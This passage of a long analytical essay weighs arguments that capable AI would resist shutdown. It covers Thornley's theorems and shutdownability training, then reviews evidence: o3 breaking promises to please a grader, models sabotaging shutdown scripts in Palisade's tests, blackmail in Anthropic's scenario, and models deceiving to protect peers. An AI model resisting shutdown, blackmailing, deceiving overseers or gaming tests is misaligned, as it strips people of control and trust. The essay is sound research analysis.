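If the robot always waits, the human should approve the code only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The old code can at worst fail harmlessly, so they do better if the robot runs it without asking and waits for approval only with the new code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a robot that wants exactly what the human wants can have reason to bypass her, even if she is perfectly rational.

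In this example, the robot could tell her which code it has. She would then approve only a match, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer, without loss, to a human who knows everything it knows. But when the human lacks some of the robot's knowledge, telling her more, telling the robot less or letting them exchange a limited number of messages can each make the robot defer less often. This matters for a superintelligence because it would probably know far more than it could explain.

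### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for agents that would accept shutdown even if they had the wrong goals. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict.

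The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, predicts its own later choices, and has no objection to tampering with the button as such. He proves that the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what happens then. Giving an agent the goal of being shut down therefore creates the opposite problem, because the agent will try to bring about its own shutdown.

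The Second Theorem suggests that an agent able to make fine enough distinctions to be useful will seldom be indifferent to the button, even if its designers want it to be. Suppose the paperclip machine is indifferent between shutting down now and carrying on to make exactly 1,000 more paperclips. It will prefer to carry on if it finds a little extra steel and expects to make 1,001, and to shut down if it expects to make only 999. The machine would therefore stop being indifferent almost every time it learned something new about its prospects.

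According to the Third Theorem, an agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will give up something now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will give up more. Suppose the paperclip machine could make a million paperclips every year from next year on, unless someone switches it off before then. If it values each year's output half as much as the previous year's, it would give up as many as 1 million paperclips now to prevent the shutdown, or as many as 9 million if it values each year's output nine tenths as much.

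Thorstad objects that Thornley's set-up leaves out the request to shut down. He says his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would suggest that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that respected people's wishes would also dislike defying them. Thornley's theorems don't rule out such an agent, because they apply only to agents that don't mind tampering.

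This defence works only if the agent cares somewhat about what people want and can understand their warnings. Carey's faulty robot ignores the instruction to stop because it mistakenly calculates that carrying on is always better for the human. Thorstad replies that an imperfectly aligned agent could still care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the theorems as a prediction, but it is less reassuring to a designer who wants the button to work even if the agent turns out much worse than expected.

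### Leaving some preferences incomplete

Thornley's own solution is to drop an assumption common to theorems of this kind, that for any two prospects an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life ends at shutdown. Such a paperclip machine would prefer a five-year life in which it makes 5 million paperclips to one in which it makes 4 million, but it would have no preference between either of those and a ten-year life in which it makes 10 million.

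Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, it doesn't become a preference when one option is slightly improved. The machine can't be indifferent between the ten-year life and each of the five-year lives, because consistency would then require it to be indifferent between making 5 million paperclips and 4 million in five years, and it prefers 5 million. A machine that could choose how long to run would pick a length at random and then make as many paperclips as it could in that time.

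In the real world, an agent can usually only change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, his agent will choose option X over option Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here l is a possible length of the agent's life, u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that length, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. The probabilities of the different lengths no longer appear, so the agent behaves as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down.

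Suppose a machine will make 100 paperclips if it runs for one year and 200 if it runs for two, and that it has a 0.9 probability of being shut down after the first year. It could reduce that probability to 0.1 by making one fewer paperclip. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 paperclips if it allows the shutdown to go ahead as planned and 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 199 = 189 if it interferes, so it interferes. Thornley's agent adds the two outcomes without weighting them by probability. It gets 100 + 200 = 300 if it doesn't interfere and 99 + 199 = 298 if it does, so it doesn't.

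However, the agent avoids interfering only because interfering would lower its total. If it could make one more paperclip by melting down the off switch, its total would be 101 + 201 = 302, and it would melt down the switch. Carey raised the same difficulty about reusing the switch's parts. Designers would have to make sure that tampering always reduced this total at least slightly.

Thorstad thinks the proposal sacrifices too much performance. Given a free choice between a short life in which it collects one coin and a long life in which it collects a thousand, Thornley's agent would choose the short life half the time. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful, and the loss is smaller when every option leaves some chance of each length, because the agent then can't choose a length at random. But it still wouldn't try to keep itself running, even when its owners would want it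 to, so they would have to do that themselves.

### Training agents not to care how long they run

Thornley and his collaborators have tested whether training can produce such agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues) tested simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. On one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it is shut down, or press a button that delays the shutdown long enough to reach a coin worth 4.

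The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. Each coin earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of the length it chose, a is the number of times it has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of lengths available. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. If the agent has chosen the long life in all of the first ten runs, choosing it again earns 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) times the usual reward, while choosing the short life earns about 1.69 times the usual reward. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, it does best to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can either way.

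The networks learned to vary their choices on grids they hadn't seen before. Depending on the training algorithm, they also collected 11 or 18 per cent more of the coins available for the length of life they chose than networks trained in the ordinary way. This measure doesn't penalise them for choosing a short life, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

In a June 2026 account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team reported results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In multiple-choice questions, Qwen gave the longer life a probability of 0.995 before training and 0.487 afterwards. The team then asked a kind of question the models hadn't met in training, in which they could make a longer life more likely by accepting a lower score for every length of life. Qwen's average probability of choosing that option was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while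 Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Accepting the lower score was Qwen's most likely answer to 59 per cent of these questions before training and 1 per cent afterwards.

These results are encouraging for a training method that never showed the models such a question, but an agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never sacrifice anything to delay its shutdown. Qwen also favoured influencing the shutdown when doing so raised its score for every length, as the theory predicts. Llama became reluctant to influence the shutdown even then, so it had apparently learned a broader aversion than its trainers intended.

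The theory also does not rule out an agent building other agents that resist shutdown. In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that it gives no guarantee against this if building them would help the agent however long it runs. He expects exact copies to be as willing to shut down as the original, and thinks an agent would find it hard to build a capable successor with different preferences. He also expects people to notice any attempt, because the agent would have no reason to give anything up to hide it.

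## Do real AI systems resemble the agents in the argument?

The off-switch models and Thornley's theorems both assume an agent that has preferences and acts on them competently. Premise 1 is that capable AI systems will be agents of this kind, and premise 3 is that their goals will differ from what people want.

### Must a capable system maximise expected utility?

Omohundro argued for expected-utility maximisers on the grounds that agents with circular preferences can be exploited. He illustrated this with a traveller who keeps going around three cities, always preferring the next one. Suppose a machine similarly prefers aluminium to steel, copper to aluminium, and steel to copper, and will pay a dollar for each swap. A trader can swap its steel for aluminium, the aluminium for copper, and the copper for steel. The machine then has steel again but has lost three dollars, and it is willing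 to repeat the trades.

Economists call this a money pump, and agents that break other rules of expected utility theory are vulnerable to similar sequences of trades. One version of the argument, which Tarsney mentions but doubts, is that training will penalise these sure losses and so get rid of the agents that suffer them. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales reconstructs the argument as two claims, that an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility to avoid exploitation, and that we should expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation. He concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks we can learn something from its failure about how to model advanced AI.

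There are reasons to doubt both steps. Training can penalise only the losses that occur during it. If nobody offers the machine this series of trades during training, its circular preferences cause no loss to penalise, so training may leave them in place. An agent can also avoid the loss while keeping its circular preferences. Before the third swap, for example, the machine could remember that it started with steel and refuse to pay to get it back.

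Thornley proposed a rule of this kind in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) for agents with preferential gaps, like those in his shutdown proposal. Such an agent might prefer a full tank of fuel to one with a litre missing, but have no preference between either tank and a battery. It might then swap the full tank for the battery, and the battery for the tank with a litre missing, and end up worse off by its own standards. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

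Even if the argument worked, it would show less than Omohundro wanted. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it twitches whenever it is switched on, and 0 to every other history. Nobody can money-pump this robot, yet it has no use for steel and no reason to guard its off switch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in 2018 that consistent behaviour needn't be directed at anything we would recognise as a goal.

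Premise 1 can hold without the money pump argument, because Bostrom's reasoning needs only an agent that plans fairly consistently for outcomes in the world. But then the premise is a prediction that people will build such agents, and they could build other kinds of systems instead.

### Limited goals and separate services

Engineers could give an agent a short time horizon. It would then lose its reason to build factories, but it would still have a reason to keep people from reaching its off switch while it works.

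An agent could also settle for a plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Suppose it accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. It does not need to take over a steelworks to raise that chance to 99.9 per cent, but its rule does not exclude that plan either. Its behaviour depends on the order in which it thinks of plans, so if the first acceptable plan is to break into a supplier's computers, it will do that.

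In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful design called a quantilizer. It starts from the plans a person might plausibly use, ranks them by how well they should achieve the goal, and picks at random from the best fraction q. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the machine copied a person. If people would do something disastrous one time in a million and the machine draws from the best 1 per cent of plans, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. But this limit applies to each task separately, so if a company's agents did a million tasks a day, it would still allow an average of up to 100 disasters a day.

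K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone would need a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. For example, one service might design a factory, another might estimate its cost and a third might look for hazards, while people chose among the designs. He argued that the services together could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including developing better services, without any of them having a long-term goal of its own.

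Today's AI products partly fit Drexler's description, since a chatbot answers a request and stops. But customers want finished work, and supervising each step takes time. Suppose a project has 20 steps that each take an AI ten minutes, and a manager needs two hours to approve each one. The project takes more than 43 hours, compared with under three and a half for an agent that doesn't wait for approval.

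Tarsney thinks people will probably choose to create increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. He says language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but people can build them into larger systems that are. In these systems, the user supplies an objective, the model makes a plan, and the system carries it out and adjusts it based on the results.

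Such systems make premise 1 much more plausible than chatbots alone would. They don't fully establish it, because an agent can work on a task for days without having any goals that extend beyond it. Drexler was right that highly capable AI need not have long-term goals, but commercial pressure makes it unsafe to assume that companies will build only systems without them.

### Two ways to get the wrong goal

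One way training can produce a misaligned agent is reward misspecification, in which the reward function scores something other than what the designers want. In an example Thorstad gives, engineers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, which left no dry tomatoes in view, and it stopped watering the plants.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function may be good, but the agent learns a different goal that also fits its training. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys as well. When researchers put it in environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Unlike the tomato agent, which a better reward function would have fixed, this agent needed more varied training, in which spare keys were common and earned nothing.

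These examples show that training can give a system an unintended goal, but Thorstad doubts that they support the larger argument. By the usual definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to be much more seriously misaligned. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so highly that achievable amounts of it would outweigh that harm.

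A paperclip machine that counted the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a billion paperclips would still disempower humanity if controlling the Earth let it make two billion more. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". A more capable agent could usually gain more by accepting such a penalty. Thorstad is right that small errors don't show that large ones are likely, but an error that is harmless in a weak system may become harmful as the system becomes more capable.

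### What language models understand

The tomato agent knew nothing about gardening beyond what its reward function taught it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around language models avoid much of this trouble. People can give such an agent its goal in ordinary English, so they don't have to express it as a reward function or hope that the agent learns it in training. The agent also records its beliefs and plans in ordinary language that people can read.

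Thorstad adds that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crude misreadings. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in Russell's story, it refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. It also rejected collecting keys while ignoring the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, as they do in people.

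This is a good answer to Russell's examples, in which machines follow instructions literally, but a weaker answer to his general argument. A system can understand a value without being motivated by it, as Dung said of moral knowledge. Thorstad tested what GPT-4o would say about a plan, which is some evidence of what it would do, since companies train models to act on the values they express. But in these tests the model had nothing to gain by acting differently from what it said.

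Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal also leaves the effects of the language model's training in place. The instructions give the system a goal, but its behaviour depends on how the model interprets them and how much weight it gives them. If training has also given the model another goal, the goal written in English in its memory may not be what guides its behaviour.

### Counting possible goals

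Some writers argue that training is likely to give models goals other than the intended ones, because so many goals are compatible with good behavior in training. An AI with almost any goal might behave well during training to avoid correction and pursue that goal later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tentatively made a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He thought we should take seriously the possibility that training would produce a goal that leads to such scheming, because these goals seem to far outnumber the ones people intend.

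The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into ten categories and then labels 100 new pictures. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, all compatible with perfect performance in training, and only one is entirely correct. If every way were equally likely, the network would get about ten right. In practice, networks often get most right, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

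Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that a network contains a separate slot for a goal, which training fills from a list of candidates. They think a goal is better understood as a summary of how a system behaves. If so, there may be no candidate goals to count.

One reply is that the argument should count the possible settings of the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Far more of these settings produce simple patterns than arbitrary ones, so counting them would lead us to expect networks to generalise well. This defends counting as a method, but it no longer shows that scheming is likely. For that, we would need to know which goals correspond to the most settings, and nobody has measured this.

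A better reply is that training may never test an agent's goals the way new pictures test a network. A network that recognises dogs only by the grass behind them will do badly on pictures of dogs indoors. But as long as the scoring is accurate, an agent that wants to please whoever scores its work can score as well as one that wants to help, on both old and new tasks. We then can't tell from good performance which goal the agent has.

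Belrose and Pope's objection succeeds against any argument that treats all the goals compatible with training as equally likely, including the one in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. It doesn't show that training favours the goals people want. Whether it does depends on what training reinforces, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Models that side with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches language models to seek reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their output. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as how much a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Most of the researchers worked at Apollo Research or OpenAI. They mainly studied OpenAI's o3 model, using four checkpoints (saved copies) from successive stages of a training run that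 aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

To separate reward-seeking from helpfulness, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides in which, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy used double marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might treat them as a test.

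They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

For o3, the researchers compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in every possible pair, using three coding-style habits. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

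Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then face a coding task that it could complete only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, their preferences were reversed. The model broke its promise at these rates:

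| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test gave the model a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, and late checkpoints again responded much more strongly than early ones.

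The late checkpoint could understand what its developers wanted and still act against it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, it recalled that the leadership regarded breaking a commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, described its own plan as "explicit deception" and broke the promise. Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o couldn't reveal this gap between understanding what developers want and being motivated to do it.

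*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A boat that learns to spin in circles for points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

The two may still be connected. Højmark and colleagues tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one set of simple tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

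The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change a model in ways the researchers didn't intend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the blogger vigji reported trying the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, without finding the effect. Training can therefore produce reward-seeking, but we don't yet know how often it does.

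The o3 result is more relevant to premise 3 than the tomato agent is, because it comes from a capable language model and a real training run. But the method can't distinguish a model whose final goal is the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, so the result doesn't show what o3's final goal was. Turner is still right to warn that training with a reward doesn't ensure an agent will pursue reward, but these experiments suggest that some training makes a model more likely to do so.

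### Why a trait can spread without being the target

A trait can become more common in training even if the reward function never mentions it. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's attempts at a task include reasoning about the grader. These attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the rest succeed 50 per cent of the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the share that includes such reasoning after one round is

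(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.118

If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 41 per cent after ten rounds and 81 per cent after 20. Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, in which the change in a trait's average depends on how closely the trait correlates with success.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to AI training. Its simplest experiment used 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and rewarded actions for a hidden quality. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

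*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring these pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

This might happen because varied training can reinforce a general strategy more often than a local trick. If a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment, training can reinforce a trick that works only there up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each local trick at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere up to 10,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reasoning about reward can be rare at the start of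 training and still dominate by the end if there is enough variety. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed.

This complicates the usual advice for preventing goal misgeneralisation, which is to make training more varied. More variety would have taught the key collector not to pursue keys for their own sake, but it might also teach a more sophisticated model to work out what each grader rewards. However, following instructions carefully also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking does better only on tasks where following the instructions doesn't earn the highest score, so its advantage depends largely on how common those tasks are.

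### Consistent errors and random ones

An AI system that makes mistakes at random may not be pursuing a wrong goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next, using a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose people ask a machine for exactly 100 paperclips a day. If it makes 103 every day, its average squared error is 9, all of it bias. If it is equally likely to make 97, 99, 101 or 103, its average output is correct and its average squared error is 5, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

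Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. They generally ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

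Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

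Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, premise 1 would be less likely to hold for long tasks, where Bostrom's and Russell's agents would be most dangerous.

Error-incoherence is a proportion, however, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If a small model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 10, its error-incoherence is 0.2. A larger model with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4 has an error-incoherence of 0.5, even though its bias and variance are both lower. The larger Qwen3 models did make fewer errors overall. Wrong answers to science questions also usually reflect a lack of knowledge or skill. They reveal little about what a system is trying to do, since a chess player, for example, can blunder at random while still trying to win.

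A system that can check its work can also reduce variance more easily. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question cut variance in proportion to their number, so ten answers left about a tenth of it. They note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, but they expect other kinds of error correction to help too.

They also expect incoherence for a more theoretical reason. Systems that optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. This is another counting argument, and Belrose and Pope's objection applies to it too. Companies don't choose systems at random, and they have strong commercial reasons to train ones that can stick to a task.

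The study's main limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks with clear right answers, on which they believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that where the objective is wrong, the resulting bias will become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer other errors. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises look like an early case of this, because it broke them consistently when it believed the grader would reward this and rarely when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

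## What tests and incidents show

The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises show that a trained model can knowingly act against its developers' wishes, but not that models seek survival, resources or control, which premises 4 and 5 predict.

A test supports those premises only if it shows a model acting to preserve itself or to gain resources or control because doing so helps with a task it already has. The test also has to rule out two simpler explanations. A model given conflicting instructions may resist shutdown only because it has misjudged which instruction its user cares about more. Language models are also trained on many stories in which computers refuse to be switched off, so a model may continue a familiar plot without expecting to gain anything by it.

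The most useful tests compare a model's behavior in two versions of the same situation, one in which staying on would help with the task and one in which it wouldn't. If the model resists shutdown equally in both, its resistance isn't a means to completing the task.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would start a script that shut the model down. The model could make the request and lose the remaining problems, or disable the script first. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but three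 OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs.

The fuller study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the message made clear that it should comply even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the message added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction".

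Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under the strictest wording. The two figures may differ because of where the instruction appeared. Palisade put it either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Models followed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which is awkward because developers normally put rules there that should outrank a user's requests.

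Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the study. It used a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and only one of the 13 models kept resisting after a fairly clear instruction. He thinks the results for the other 12 might count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had been given a task and no indication that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

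But Russell's coffee robot is in that same situation. Nobody mentioned survival to these models, and the most capable ones still usually kept the script from shutting them down, as Russell argued an agent that cared only about its task would. The instruction to comply gave them something else to care about, and GPT-5 and o3 then nearly always allowed the shutdown. Thorstad is right that the study gives little reason to expect most models to defy a clear order, but it does suggest that models can work out for themselves that avoiding shutdown helps them finish a task.

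### The DeepMind reanalysis

A team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models rebuilt Palisade's test to find out why models resisted shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next task immediately after the shutdown message. Under this strict standard, a model that looked at the script first and then let itself be shut down counted as noncompliant.

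| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer wording also specified that Gemini should comply by continuing to request tasks, because the model had sometimes interpreted compliance as no longer responding. With this wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

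The team concluded that conflicting instructions explain the resistance better than a wish to survive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini's written reasoning supports this conclusion. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning referred to a need to complete its task, or at least save its progress. In 33 per cent of the failures without advance warning, and 89 per cent of those with it, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge.

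These results depend on how the instructions are worded. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's when the team tried them. Also, seeing no failures in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that a model will always obey. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing none. A model with that failure rate, put in the same situation a million times a day, would fail about 3,000 times a day.

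In the table's last row, Gemini never resisted once it had finished its work, which is good evidence against a survival instinct. But Bostrom's thesis also predicts this result, because staying on no longer helped with anything. Finishing the task also removes the conflict between the instructions, which makes the comparison less conclusive. In the two rows above, the task is unfinished and the priority is clear, so staying on would still have helped Gemini finish, but it gave more weight to the shutdown instruction.

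The online debate that followed focused more on what people should fear than on the data. One member of the DeepMind team distinguished a model that pursues whatever task it receives from one with its own goal that persists across sessions. He found the first much less worrying, because people can write constraints into its instructions and give them priority. A critic replied that the distinction makes little difference to the risk, because if a model works out afresh in every session that avoiding shutdown helps with its task, it will avoid shutdown consistently, whatever the task is.

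The critic also argued that nobody can write instructions against every unwelcome step that might help with a task. A model told to accept shutdown may still do other things its user would hate, such as reporting the user to the authorities. The DeepMind team agreed that their wording did not solve the general problem. A broader rule might work, such as never doing anything the developers would object to if they fully understood it, but the team's experiments tested only instructions that mentioned shutdown.

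### Blackmail with and without a goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to separating a model's pursuit of survival from its pursuit of a task, because its researchers varied both the model's goal and the threat to the model. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. When given a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent.

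Anthropic found at least some willingness to do harm in models from every major developer it tested. In a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the company says this behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". It also says it knew of no such case outside testing.

The researchers then removed the goal and told the model that its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, although on Bostrom's account an agent in this position should stand aside for its more capable successor. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system shared their priorities, and a few asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive,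 faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

DeepMind's explanation doesn't apply to this result, because the models had no assigned task for the shutdown to interrupt. Bostrom's applies only to the models that distrusted the claim about their replacement. Imitation is also a serious possibility, because the emails contain a secret, a deadline and a man with something to lose, and many readers would guess what comes next. The study is therefore strong evidence that models from 2025 would do harm under such conditions, but weak evidence that they did it as a means to another goal.

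### Models that protect other models

Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested newer models in 2026 and found that some would also protect other AI systems. According to OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that used deception or manipulation to keep another system from being shut down, although nobody had told them to. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had dealt with on friendly terms.

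Fortune contrasts this with work by a Google DeepMind team, which found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. The team said businesses hardly ever write such prompts. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't explain the resistance to shutdown found in this study, because it is hard to see how saving another model would help these models with their tasks. The researchers suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents, or something like solidarity. A second article in Fortune (2026) adds that models may have learned the pattern from human writing, in which people protect those they care about.

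Such behaviour could still be dangerous. Brad Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training, or the character a model adopts, can give it a tendency to seek power independently of any plan. He worries about models that are excellent at well-defined tasks such as hacking but poor at judging whether a larger plan makes sense. A model like that might carry out dangerous steps towards taking power with no plausible chance of succeeding. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, by contrast, would wait until its chance of success was high enough.

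### When a model suspects a test

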